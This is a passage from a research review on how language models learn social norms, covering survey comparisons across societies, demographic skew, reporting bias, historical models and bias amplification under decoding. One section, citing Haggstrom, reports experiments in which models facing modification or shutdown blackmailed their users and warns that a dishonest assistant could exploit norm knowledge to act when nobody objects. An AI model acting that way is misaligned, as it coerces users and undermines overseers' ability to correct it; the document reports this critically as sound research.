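| Model | Average distance from the group average | Raters beaten | Raters beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R², at 0.91, but a larger average error than GPT-4.5. It was slightly better at predicting which scenarios people find more acceptable than others, but slightly worse at predicting their exact ratings.

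### Why an estimate of the average beats most people

The result is less surprising than it sounds, as a small example with invented ratings shows.

| | Eating on a bus | Singing in the park | Phoning at a family dinner | Average distance from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Carla | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1.67 |
| David | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.33 |
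| Group average | 5 | 7 | 2 | |
| Model's estimate | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

The model predicts the average more accurately overall than any of the four people, although its predictions are never exactly right and Ben's are twice. Ben is less accurate overall because he likes public singing much more than the others do. Everyone has a few unusual opinions like this, and over 50 scenarios the resulting errors add up to more than the model's small ones.

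Amina may also know that other passengers dislike people eating on the bus, but she and the other survey participants were asked only for their own ratings. The researchers asked the model to predict the average rating.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard and only partly a personal preference. That is plausible for fighting in church but less so for chewing gum on a date, where people's own tastes presumably count for more. People also use scales differently, and someone who never gives a 0 or a 9 will miss the average on extreme scenarios even if they know the norm. It would be fairer to have people predict the average too, which Strimling and colleagues suggest for future research.

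Language models may also be best suited to tasks like estimating an average. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) adopts the working assumption that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training data. If so, its judgments in effect pool the opinions of a huge number of people, while each rater has only their own experience.

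The range of scenarios probably helped as well. People mind fighting and spitting nearly everywhere and mind talking and laughing hardly anywhere, so a model could predict much of the variation from the behavior alone.

Even so, an average error of 0.68 on a ten-point scale is impressive. It is evidence that a system can learn which everyday behaviour people accept without having lived among them. Strimling and colleagues go further and attribute the result to statistical learning from language alone. Their experiment cannot establish that, because all four models had been through post-training. Finding out how much comes from predicting text would require running the same test on base models.

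### Reading in church

The models' largest errors came mostly from scenarios where the situation changes what a behaviour means. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model's estimate fits someone reading a novel during the sermon. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave estimates that were too low, but GPT-5's was 1.62 points too high.

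All four models underrated the acceptability of mumbling at the movies, by 2.1 to 3.0 points. Mumbling is the least disruptive way to say something to a friend in a cinema, though it is usually bad manners. The models also overrated kissing at the movies, perhaps because films and novels portray it more favorably than other moviegoers see it.

Across all 555 scenarios, the models tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. A developer who checks one model's verdict against another's will miss many mistakes, because the second model often makes them too. Strimling and colleagues think the shared errors may mark a limit of learning from text. They could also come from similar training data, in which case better data might fix them.

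The scenarios leave out a great deal, above all who has power over whom. In "Flirt at a job interview", either the interviewer or the applicant could be flirting. An applicant who flirts is being foolish, while an interviewer who flirts is abusing their power over an applicant who may be afraid to object. The survey produced one average for both. "Shout in class" similarly covers a teacher shouting at a child and a child shouting at a teacher. A model can match these averages perfectly without distinguishing the two cases. NormBank's roles would be a natural way to test whether a model distinguishes them.

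### Ninety societies

A test in one country also can't show how well a model can predict differences in norms between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling made a much larger comparison in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026). They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, made up of 15 behaviours in 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They then had four models estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

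| Model | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Average correlation across societies | Average correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column resembles the American result. Within each society, the models predicted well which scenarios people find more acceptable. But a model could do well here by ranking the scenarios the same way for every society, since people almost everywhere mind shouting more than talking.

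The first two columns measure how well the models capture differences between societies. For each scenario, the researchers compared how much the models' estimates and the survey averages varied between societies. The estimates varied less than half as much. The researchers then tested whether the models correctly identified which societies were strict or permissive, and the correlations were weak. In a single scenario, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the estimates accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation between societies.

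Noise in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues still found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.40. The models' ratings varied less than people's between countries but more between scenarios within a society, so a general tendency to give moderate ratings doesn't explain it either.

GPT-5, which beat 99.1 per cent of American raters in the earlier study, beat an average of 55 per cent of respondents here, and only 5 per cent in the society where it did worst. The drop is large, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different scenarios and scales.

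The models did much better on kissing and flirting. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models were generally more accurate about behaviour that respondents called vulgar, even after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies differ over it. A likely reason is that people write about where it is acceptable to kiss in public, but seldom about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

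Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In 16 societies, it raised the average correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall in spread. But some of the extra spread probably came from the languages themselves. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation could not create a difference between them, and none of the models recovered the real difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

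When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' answers were close to those they gave for the United States, which was the nearest match for three models and the second nearest, after Australia, for Claude Opus 4.6. However, depending on the model, between 3 and 23 other societies had survey results closer to these default answers than the American results were. The default answers therefore reflect how the models represent American norms, which differs from what Americans report.

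The models were even worse at estimating how ratings had changed over time. Eriksson and colleagues had them estimate ratings from twenty years earlier and compared their estimates with a survey from 2000 to 2003. Predicting that every scenario had become more acceptable would have been right 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right between 46 and 52 per cent of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that rule, at 65 per cent.

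In the average society, 70 per cent of the survey's respondents were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. But the survey's results on values such as belief in God agree well with those of representative surveys, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy. Three of the four models date from 2026, though later models may do better.

### Whose judgement the models match

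People within one country also disagree. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used 400 rules from *Social Chemistry 101*. For each rule, 50 people had estimated how many people would agree with it, choosing from five options that ranged from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. The researchers asked 11 models the same question in August 2024 and counted how many steps on this scale separated each model's answer from the most common answer in each demographic group.

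Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models may underrepresent everyone else.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only 100 people took part, so some groups must have been small. Age, marriage and parenthood are also hard to separate, since many people in their twenties are single and childless. The main results show which group was closest but not how much closer it was. The participants agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, so a group's most common answer may not have been much of a norm. The prompt's layout also had large effects. On rules based on one of the Reddit forums, Llama 3.1 8B was 0.77 steps from the human answer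 with a plain question and 2.56 steps away when the prompt described the options in more detail. The study gives reason to suspect a skew towards the young, but measuring it would require a larger sample.

### Reversing the norm

Small changes of wording can help show whether a model has learned a norm or only its usual phrasing. Changing a few words can reverse people's judgement while leaving most of a sentence intact, and a model that relies on resemblance will give nearly the same answer to both versions. Even one preposition may matter. Talat and colleagues discuss an example from the Delphi paper that compares stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" and "over a cheeseburger". They point out that the first phrase could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it.

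Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, made such changes systematically because they were interested in groups whose norms differ from the majority's. They started from a dataset that pairs a stated norm, such as "fat shaming is mean", with one action that follows it and one that breaks it. They then wrote a reversed version of each norm ("it's good to fat shame") and a permissive version ("it's okay to fat shame"). Under the reversed norm, the action originally labeled unacceptable becomes acceptable and vice versa. Under the permissive norm, both are acceptable.

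Seven models were trained on the usual norms and tested on the reversed ones. They scored between 19 and 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A model that ignores the stated norm and judges only the action will get a reversed item wrong exactly when it gets the original right, so its two scores will add up to 100 per cent. DistilBERT scored 78.0 per cent on the usual norms and 22.1 per cent on the reversed ones, so it was apparently not using the stated norm at all. ALBERT scored 94.2 and 45.5 per cent, which suggests that it used the norm some of the time. On the permissive norms, all seven models scored about 50 per cent, as they would if they kept marking one action in each pair as wrong.

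Training on all three kinds of norm together largely solved the problem. ALBERT then scored 90.8 per cent on the usual norms and 88.1 per cent on the reversed ones. The models could follow unusual norms only after training on examples where the usual verdict was wrong.

These models are very small by the standards of late 2026, and none was a chatbot. A current system would probably do much better with a norm stated so bluntly. A more demanding test would leave the norm unstated and change who does what to whom. "The manager told the intern to fetch lunch" and "the intern told the manager to fetch lunch" contain the same words, but the first describes an ordinary request and the second a surprising one. If a model's ratings differed within many such pairs as people's do, that would be much better evidence that it represents the norm than a close match to average ratings.

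### Who reacts to a breach

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, varied one fact of this kind, the relationship between someone who breaks a norm and someone who sees it happen. Cristina Bicchieri, a co-author, holds that a norm depends partly on expectations about what others demand and may punish. The researchers asked 871 Americans how observers would react, and how they should react, to 450 breaches from *Social Chemistry 101*. Some observers were close friends and family, some were coworkers and acquaintances, and some were strangers.

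People expected doing nothing to account for 22 per cent of reactions among friends and family, 38 per cent among acquaintances and 60 per cent among strangers. They expected verbal or physical confrontation to account for 35, 12.5 and 8 per cent, respectively. A sister can tell someone off for skipping their mother's birthday, but a stranger who told them off would also be breaking a norm.

Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models predicted too much punishment, overestimating both gossip and verbal confrontation. The open models, which are smaller, overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66 percentage points. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, whereas people still favoured restraint. People also often expected friends and family to feel some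 shame or guilt about the breach themselves, which might lead them to help put things right. The models predicted this gentler reaction much less often.

Rai and colleagues also reduced the reactions to a yes-or-no question of whether the observer would punish the breach at all. The models were least accurate about strangers. For friends, family and acquaintances, they were worse at predicting what people should do than what people would do. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of scores for "would", but both are higher than the scores for "should". This suggests that the models capture how people behave better than what people expect of one another. Alternatively, the raters may have disagreed more about "should". Some scenarios had only three raters, which makes the majority view unreliable.

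The human raters were also predicting what observers would do, not reporting what they did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others punish. If the raters did so here, the models are even further from real behaviour than from the raters' answers. Eriksson and colleagues found a milder form of the same harshness. All four of their models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than respondents did.

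Rai and colleagues suggest that text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, and that post-training rewards firm moral judgements. They tested only post-trained models, so they could not separate these causes. The error could mislead users. If someone asks how the neighbours will react to a noisy party, a chatbot may say that they will be angry and complain, when most would put up with it. If many people get such answers, they may come to believe that their communities are harsher than they are. Leibo and colleagues defend a theory of appropriateness in which norms consist of patterns of approval and disapproval. On that theory, a model that mispredicts the reactions has got part of the norm wrong.

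### Knowing a norm and following it

A model that predicted every reaction correctly might still behave badly. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, Haggstrom (2025) praises Strimling and colleagues' study but criticises a blog post by three of its authors for confusing a model's knowledge of norms with its inclination to follow them. He cites experiments in which models facing modification or shutdown blackmailed their users. He has little doubt that those models had information showing that blackmail violates social norms.

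Haggstrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who draws a comparison with imperial China, where candidates for office had to write essays on Confucian ethics. According to Yudkowsky, the examination selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, which did not make them ethical officials. A survey of norms has the same weakness when it is used to test a model's conduct. Asking the model to predict the average answer makes this worse, because the task is then explicitly to work out what other people would say.

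An assistant's knowledge of norms is still worth testing, because a survey can reveal gaps before anyone relies on the assistant. But a dishonest assistant could use that knowledge to choose the moments when nobody would object.

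## What the written record leaves out

A language model learns only about norms that leave some trace in text, whereas survey designers can ask about any behaviour they think of. Many norms leave very little trace because people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, some groups publish far more than others, and people who suffer a harm may not yet have a word for it.

### What goes without saying

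How often people mention something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme discussed this problem, known as reporting bias, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), a paper about programs that collect general knowledge from text. In the very large text collection they examined, "murdered" occurs several times as often as "blinked", although nearly everyone blinks thousands of times a day and very few people ever murder anyone. Writers seldom mention blinking because they assume readers know about it, but they report murders because they are newsworthy.

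Suppose the staff of an office wash their cups 990 times in every 1,000 and leave them dirty the other ten. If somebody sends a message about five of the dirty cups and only one of the clean ones, five of the six messages will be about dirty cups. A program that relied on the messages alone would estimate that people leave their cups dirty 83 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

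The program would have the descriptive norm backwards, but it could still get the injunctive norm right, because the five messages are complaints. So reporting bias probably distorts what a model learns about common behaviour more than what it learns about disapproval, as long as people sometimes break the norm. When everybody obeys a norm, nobody has a reason to complain, so hardly anyone has written that train passengers must not stroke the hair of the stranger in front. A model can probably infer that rule from text about touching strangers, but text offers less evidence about norms such as how long a pause invites someone else to speak, since most writing leaves the pauses out.

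Frequent mention of a norm is ambiguous too. A swimming pool with six signs against running may have unusually careful managers, or children who keep running. Rai and colleagues found that models predict more gossip and confrontation after a breach than people do. Reporting bias could help explain this, since few people write about breaches that everyone ignored.

Writers differ in what they find too obvious to mention. A Victorian family with a maid might fill their letters with quarrels and never mention that she ate alone in the kitchen. The maid was reminded of that rule at every meal, but she was much less likely to leave letters that anyone kept.

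### Who does the writing

One recent model shows how narrow the surviving record can be. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, which they trained only on English text from 1700 to 1913. Of its 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 97.7 per cent come from a collection of digitised books from Harvard Library, 0.36 per cent from parliamentary debates, and 0.07 per cent from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Trials are one of the few places in such a corpus where servants and street sellers speak at any length, and even there a shorthand writer took down their words.

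The Harvard figure shows which library kept the books, not who wrote them. But a person usually needed enough education and time to write a book, a publisher to print it, and a library to keep it before their views could reach this model. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that surviving text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions, and that digitisation and model training can make the imbalance worse.

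The skew can show in a model's output. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. A commentary on it, *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, reports that many of the model's personas are Londoners and that the personas' professions include physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (typesetter).

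The web lets far more people publish, but they are still not a representative sample of humanity. Most people do not speak English, yet Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classed only about 8 per cent of the models' training tokens as "multilingual". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that English-centred text can pull models towards Western values, perhaps even when they work in other languages. That could contribute to the compressed cultural differences that Eriksson and colleagues measured.

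Counting the text about a group does not solve the problem either, because marginalised groups may appear in training text through outsiders' descriptions (Neuman, 2026, *Justice After Identity*). A thousand reports by caseworkers about tenants in arrears contain plenty of text about poverty, but they mostly record what the caseworkers thought was worth noting.

### A harm without a name

More writing by the people affected would not help much if they lacked the concepts to describe what was happening to them. The best-known example is Carmita Wood, a Black single mother who started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) tells her story in detail. After five years at the laboratory, Wood became the first woman to hold the post of administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished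 professor. He would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand suggestively in his pocket. The stress gave her chronic pain in one arm. She resigned in 1974 after the university refused her request for a transfer.

When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She could not describe what had happened and gave only "personal" reasons, so the state rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went for help to Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about the behaviour and needed a name for it to use in advertising, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

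The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006) calls what happened at the benefits office a hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. In Clanchy's summary, her account has three parts. Someone tries and fails to make an experience understandable, to themselves or to others. They have an interest in its being understood, as Wood did because she needed the money. A significant cause of the failure is hermeneutical marginalisation, which means that a group has little or no part in the activities that produce and spread interpretations of social life, such as law, journalism and scholarship.

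The last condition separates injustice from bad luck. A patient in 1700 who could not explain an illness that no doctor understood was unlucky. Wood, by contrast, lacked a suitable concept partly because women had so little say in making the shared ones. She could have said that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that would also describe a colleague with a mildly annoying habit.

Fricker thinks that Wood could not fully understand the experience. Clanchy notes that several later writers doubt this, since Wood chose to take the problem to a feminist group. The dispute affects what a model could learn. If nobody understood the harm, no text from the time could explain it. If Wood and many other women understood it well enough but officials did not, their understanding may survive in letters, diaries and testimony. Either way, the state's files would record that Wood left for personal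 reasons, and a model trained on thousands of such files would learn that women often leave jobs for such reasons.

Some people also wrote about what the record leaves out. As Clanchy points out, Anna Julia Cooper in 1892 blamed white men's dominance of the "world of thought" for inaccurate and unfair accounts of Black women's condition. In 1963, Betty Friedan described American women's dissatisfaction as a problem that had no name. A model can therefore learn from the record that something is missing from it, if it gives such evidence enough weight.

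### From power to the model

These gaps suggest an argument that models trained on text will see norms mostly from the side of the powerful.

1. Where groups have unequal power, the concepts a society shares mostly fit the experience of the more powerful.
2. Shared concepts shape what people write, and the more powerful groups also write and publish more of it.
3. A model that learns by predicting text weights each pattern by how often it occurs.
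4. Such a model will therefore describe norms mostly as the powerful see them, and will overlook or play down harms to everyone else.

The first premise is a tendency, not a rule. *Hermeneutical Injustice*, a paper on blood sports and the English Defence League, says only that shared meanings "often" reflect mainly the experience of the more powerful. The term "sexual harassment" is an exception, since it came from a small group of women with no official standing. The second premise has good historical support, though the web has weakened it.

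The third premise is true only in a limited sense, because a model predicts each word from the words before it. Imagine 1,000 passages from the 1980s about a manager who keeps touching a secretary. Mainstream magazines printed 980 of them, and 5 per cent of those treat the touching as a serious wrong. Feminist newsletters printed the other 20, and 90 per cent of those condemn him. Overall, 67 passages, or 6.7 per cent, condemn the manager. But a model that matched these frequencies exactly would condemn him 90 per cent of the time when continuing a newsletter and 5 per cent of the time when continuing a magazine. Overall frequency determines what the model writes when the preceding text gives no clue to the source, but the model can still retain the minority view in full.

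Neuman adds that a model learns more from some passages than others, depending on repetition, document quality, and the connections between ideas. A minority position that belongs to a coherent intellectual tradition might influence a model more than a common but poorly expressed intuition. This is a hypothesis, and Neuman's draft proposes ways to investigate a model's sense of justice but reports no results.

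The remaining claim is about which tradition a chatbot draws on by default. It is still serious, because most users ask for advice without naming one. A secretary who asks how to handle a "friendly" manager may get the magazine's answer.

### Asking for the missing view

One reply is that protest and testimony are in the text too, so a user or developer can ask for them. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives some support to both this reply and the concern it answers. Asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. The model could write less typical stories, but it needed a cue, and sometimes the cue failed. In a story that began with a nurse "and his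 partner", the model contrived the plot to make the nurse a woman.

Rios-Sialer argues that this narrowness starts with gaps in the data and that models and post-training then add to it. The nurse experiment cannot separate these causes because it tested only one post-trained model on one kind of story. Most nurses are women, so the default also partly reflects real life.

Prompting a model to adopt a viewpoint has limits that changing its training data can overcome. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that showing a modern model passages of period prose did not make it write convincingly in that style. A tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 did much better, although its text made less sense.

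Neuman distinguishes three degrees of imitation. A model told to answer as a poor woman might use the right vocabulary, match the average survey answers of poor women, or reproduce how they weigh conflicting interests and disagree with one another. Only the last would justify treating the model as a serious simulation of their moral reasoning. Neuman suggests testing it on people whose identities suggest conflicting views, such as poor conservatives, since a model that relies on stereotypes will treat them as only poor or only conservative. Even an accurate simulation would not give people a say in the decisions that concern them.

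A more ambitious reply is that a model can combine ideas no single author held. Farley's group did something like this when its members compared experiences that each might have thought were hers alone. A model trained on thousands of separate accounts might detect the same pattern even if no one had named it. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the impartial view from nowhere that some philosophers have sought. But this works only if the accounts exist. Comparing a thousand forms that give "personal reasons" for leaving would not reveal why the women left.

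### Models that stop in the past

Models trained only on old text provide a partial test, because we know which norms changed later. The written record reflects such changes. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) used word statistics to trace how attitudes to slavery and democracy shifted over centuries.

Yakura and colleagues had talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI, complete the same sentences about 12 moral questions. Talkie's completions described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", because racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage". They described the death penalty for murder as justifiable, and usually described hitting a child who misbehaves the same way. The two models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions.

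That number exaggerates the general difference between the models, because the researchers deliberately chose contested questions. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so they made it choose between two options.

It is also hard to tell whether talkie's verdicts match what people thought in 1930. For eight of the questions, Yakura and colleagues compared the verdicts with the oldest available American polls, which date from the mid-1930s to 1969. The verdicts matched the majority view on five. Guessing by coin toss would match at least five 36 per cent of the time. The mismatches might come from changes in opinion after 1930, from errors by the model, or from differences between the people who answered pollsters and those whose writing was published. Only the last would show that the written record misrepresented public opinion.

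Historical models can also connect ideas differently from modern ones. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a model of nineteenth-century text placed "progress" close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern one placed it close to "improvement" and "invention". This doesn't show whether the writers admired conquest, since critics of empire used the same words together.

In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth expect models of this kind to reproduce a period's normative judgements more reliably than modern models told to imitate that period. They also report a warning that such models condense whatever archives survived and were digitised, and so may repeat colonial hierarchies. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, raises the further doubt that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them.

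Yakura and colleagues also let 121 people chat with talkie, and many of them pointed out that its statements supporting equality in general contradicted its judgements about particular groups. The paper mentions this only briefly, but it may be the most interesting result for the argument about power. If the model learned both attitudes from old text, that text contained a principle that conflicted with its prejudices and that a reader could have used to criticise them. Talkie evidently did not produce such criticism unprompted.

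However, the general endorsement of equality may be modern. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to help turn talkie into a chatbot, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. Some later text also slipped into its training data, so it can produce information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If talkie's output condemned something its own era accepted, researchers would first have to rule out the influence of later sources.

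Levine and colleagues want to use historical models to test whether a machine can arrive at ideas that came after its training text. So far the results are modest. After seeing a few examples, models trained on pre-1931 text could write some very short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. Given a function that shifted each letter forward five places, one model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

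A moral version of this test could use Wood's case. Researchers would describe the professor's conduct to a historical model in neutral words, ask whether he had wronged her, and then describe other workplaces to see whether the model identified the same wrong there. They could compare its answers with those of talkie's twin, a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text. To pass, the historical model would have to identify the professor's power over Wood's job as part of the harm. Judging only that he had behaved badly would not be enough, because people in 1930 already condemned men who "took liberties".

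## How a skew in the text reaches the output

A model can learn the proportions in its training text exactly and still produce more skewed output. Several steps lie between the training text and the output, and each can strengthen a skew, weaken it or spread it to new subjects.

### One association, step by step

Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The engineer opened", and the next word is "his" in 700 of them and "her" in 300. In real text, these counts depend on who becomes an engineer, who writes, and whom they write about. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, which examined English text by gender, race and class together, found that powerful groups are mentioned more often than others and described more favorably.

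Ideal training turns these counts into probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, which neither adds to the skew nor reduces it.

The model must also handle cases that the text barely covers. Suppose the text mentions only ten tribologists (people who study friction and wear), six of them women. That is very little evidence, and the word "tribologist" often appears near "bearings", "lubricant" and "engineer". The model may therefore give tribologists roughly the same 70/30 split as engineers, even though most of the tribologists in the text were women.

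Finally, something has to pick a word. The model supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding uses them to produce text. Plain sampling picks each word as often as its probability says. Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest word. A setting called temperature, written T, covers the range between them and beyond. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

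q(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible next words v. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring 0.7 gives 0.49 and squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so the new probability of "his" is 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84 per cent.

| Decoding | "his" | "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

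The model's probabilities are the same in every row and match the text perfectly. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain every day may be just as accurate, but someone who wants to win as many daily bets on the weather as possible will bet on rain every time.

The effect is larger for a whole character than for a single word. If an engineer in a story has five independent traits, and the stereotypical version of each has a probability of 70 per cent, then 17 per cent of the engineers will be stereotypical in all five ways under plain sampling. That share rises to 43 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and to 100 per cent under greedy decoding.

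*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if plain sampling has a 3 per cent chance of picking an implausible word each time, a 500-word text will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then builds on the mistake. Most systems therefore also discard the least likely words before choosing. If the probabilities are 70 per cent for "his", 25 for "her" and 5 for "their", a rule that keeps the most likely words until their probabilities total at least 90 per cent will discard "their", so a word that would have been chosen 5 per cent of the time is never chosen.

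A higher temperature does not reliably reduce bias, though. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the bias rate of programs written by Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 51 to 43 per cent as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, while Qwen3 8B hardly changed. But in *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, the same change raised average agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43. These results are compatible, because a higher temperature makes a model's less likely answers more common, so a model that usually rejects a prejudiced statement will agree with it more often. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested four models and found no single temperature that minimised bias in all of them.

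### Measuring bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. In the classic example, *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a system to label what was happening in photographs and who was doing it. The cook was a man in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, but the system labelled the cook as a man in only 16 per cent of new ones. (The abstract's figures of 33 and 68 per cent are the gaps between women and men.) Across all the activities they studied, the average amplification was 5 percentage points.

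The system had to output a single set of labels for each picture, so this resembles the greedy row in the table. When a picture is unclear, such a system always outputs the more common label. Zhao and colleagues then required the labels across the whole collection to stay close to the training proportions. This raised the share of male cooks to 20 per cent and cut the average amplification for activities by 40.5 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

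In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) later examined when amplification happens. They trained models to sort pictures into two classes, inverting some of the pictures and controlling how closely inversion was associated with one class. The models amplified this artificial bias mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class itself. When the class was easier to recognise, the models weakened the bias early in training. Models with too little capacity amplified it strongly, probably because they relied on whatever was easiest to detect. If language models behave similarly, using them to sort job applications is risky, because an applicant's sex is often obvious from a first name, while their ability is much harder to judge.

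Some reported amplification comes from an unfair comparison. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures of 62 occupations made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the pictures in its training data. Women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10 per cent in the generated ones. However, the prompts did not mention gender, while many of the training captions did. Among training pictures whose captions did not mention gender, 10 per cent of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated ones.

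Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification as the increase in a picture set's distance from an even split.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions that also resemble the prompts | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

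The better comparisons explain most of the gap, but someone who asks for a picture of an engineer will still get a man nine times out of ten. This is partly due to how people write captions. They mentioned gender for 68 per cent of the female mechanics but only 30 per cent of the male ones, presumably because a female mechanic seemed worth remarking on. A model that learns this habit accurately will treat "mechanic" with no stated gender as a man. This is another case of reporting bias, which also affects ordinary text.

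Other studies compare a model's output with the world instead of with its training data. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women are 82 per cent of social workers in the United States but only 22 per cent of those in pictures by Stable Diffusion 2.1. That gap matters to people who see the pictures, but a developer can't tell from it whether the training data or the model is responsible.

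Few studies can compare a language model's output with its training text, because few developers release the text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Thaler and others, which found that OLMo 7B, an open base model, amplified the links between gender and occupation in its training text. The paper's own experiment shows that post-training can move the output in a direction that is hard to predict from the data.

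Researchers had the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating anyone's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If the base model made half its characters women, that last increase would raise the share to 76 per cent. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, women made up a larger share of the characters than of the American workforce. Yet the example answers mostly associated these occupations with men, and contained only 7.7 per cent more words for women than for men.

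The base model received a different kind of prompt, which could account for part of the first increase. The later increases are better evidence because those models all received the same prompt. Although women appeared more often, the base model's stereotyped associations between women and certain jobs persisted. When the prompts did state gender, post-training also made stories about men much more varied, while stories about women gained less variety at first and showed no detectable gain after the later stages.

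### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

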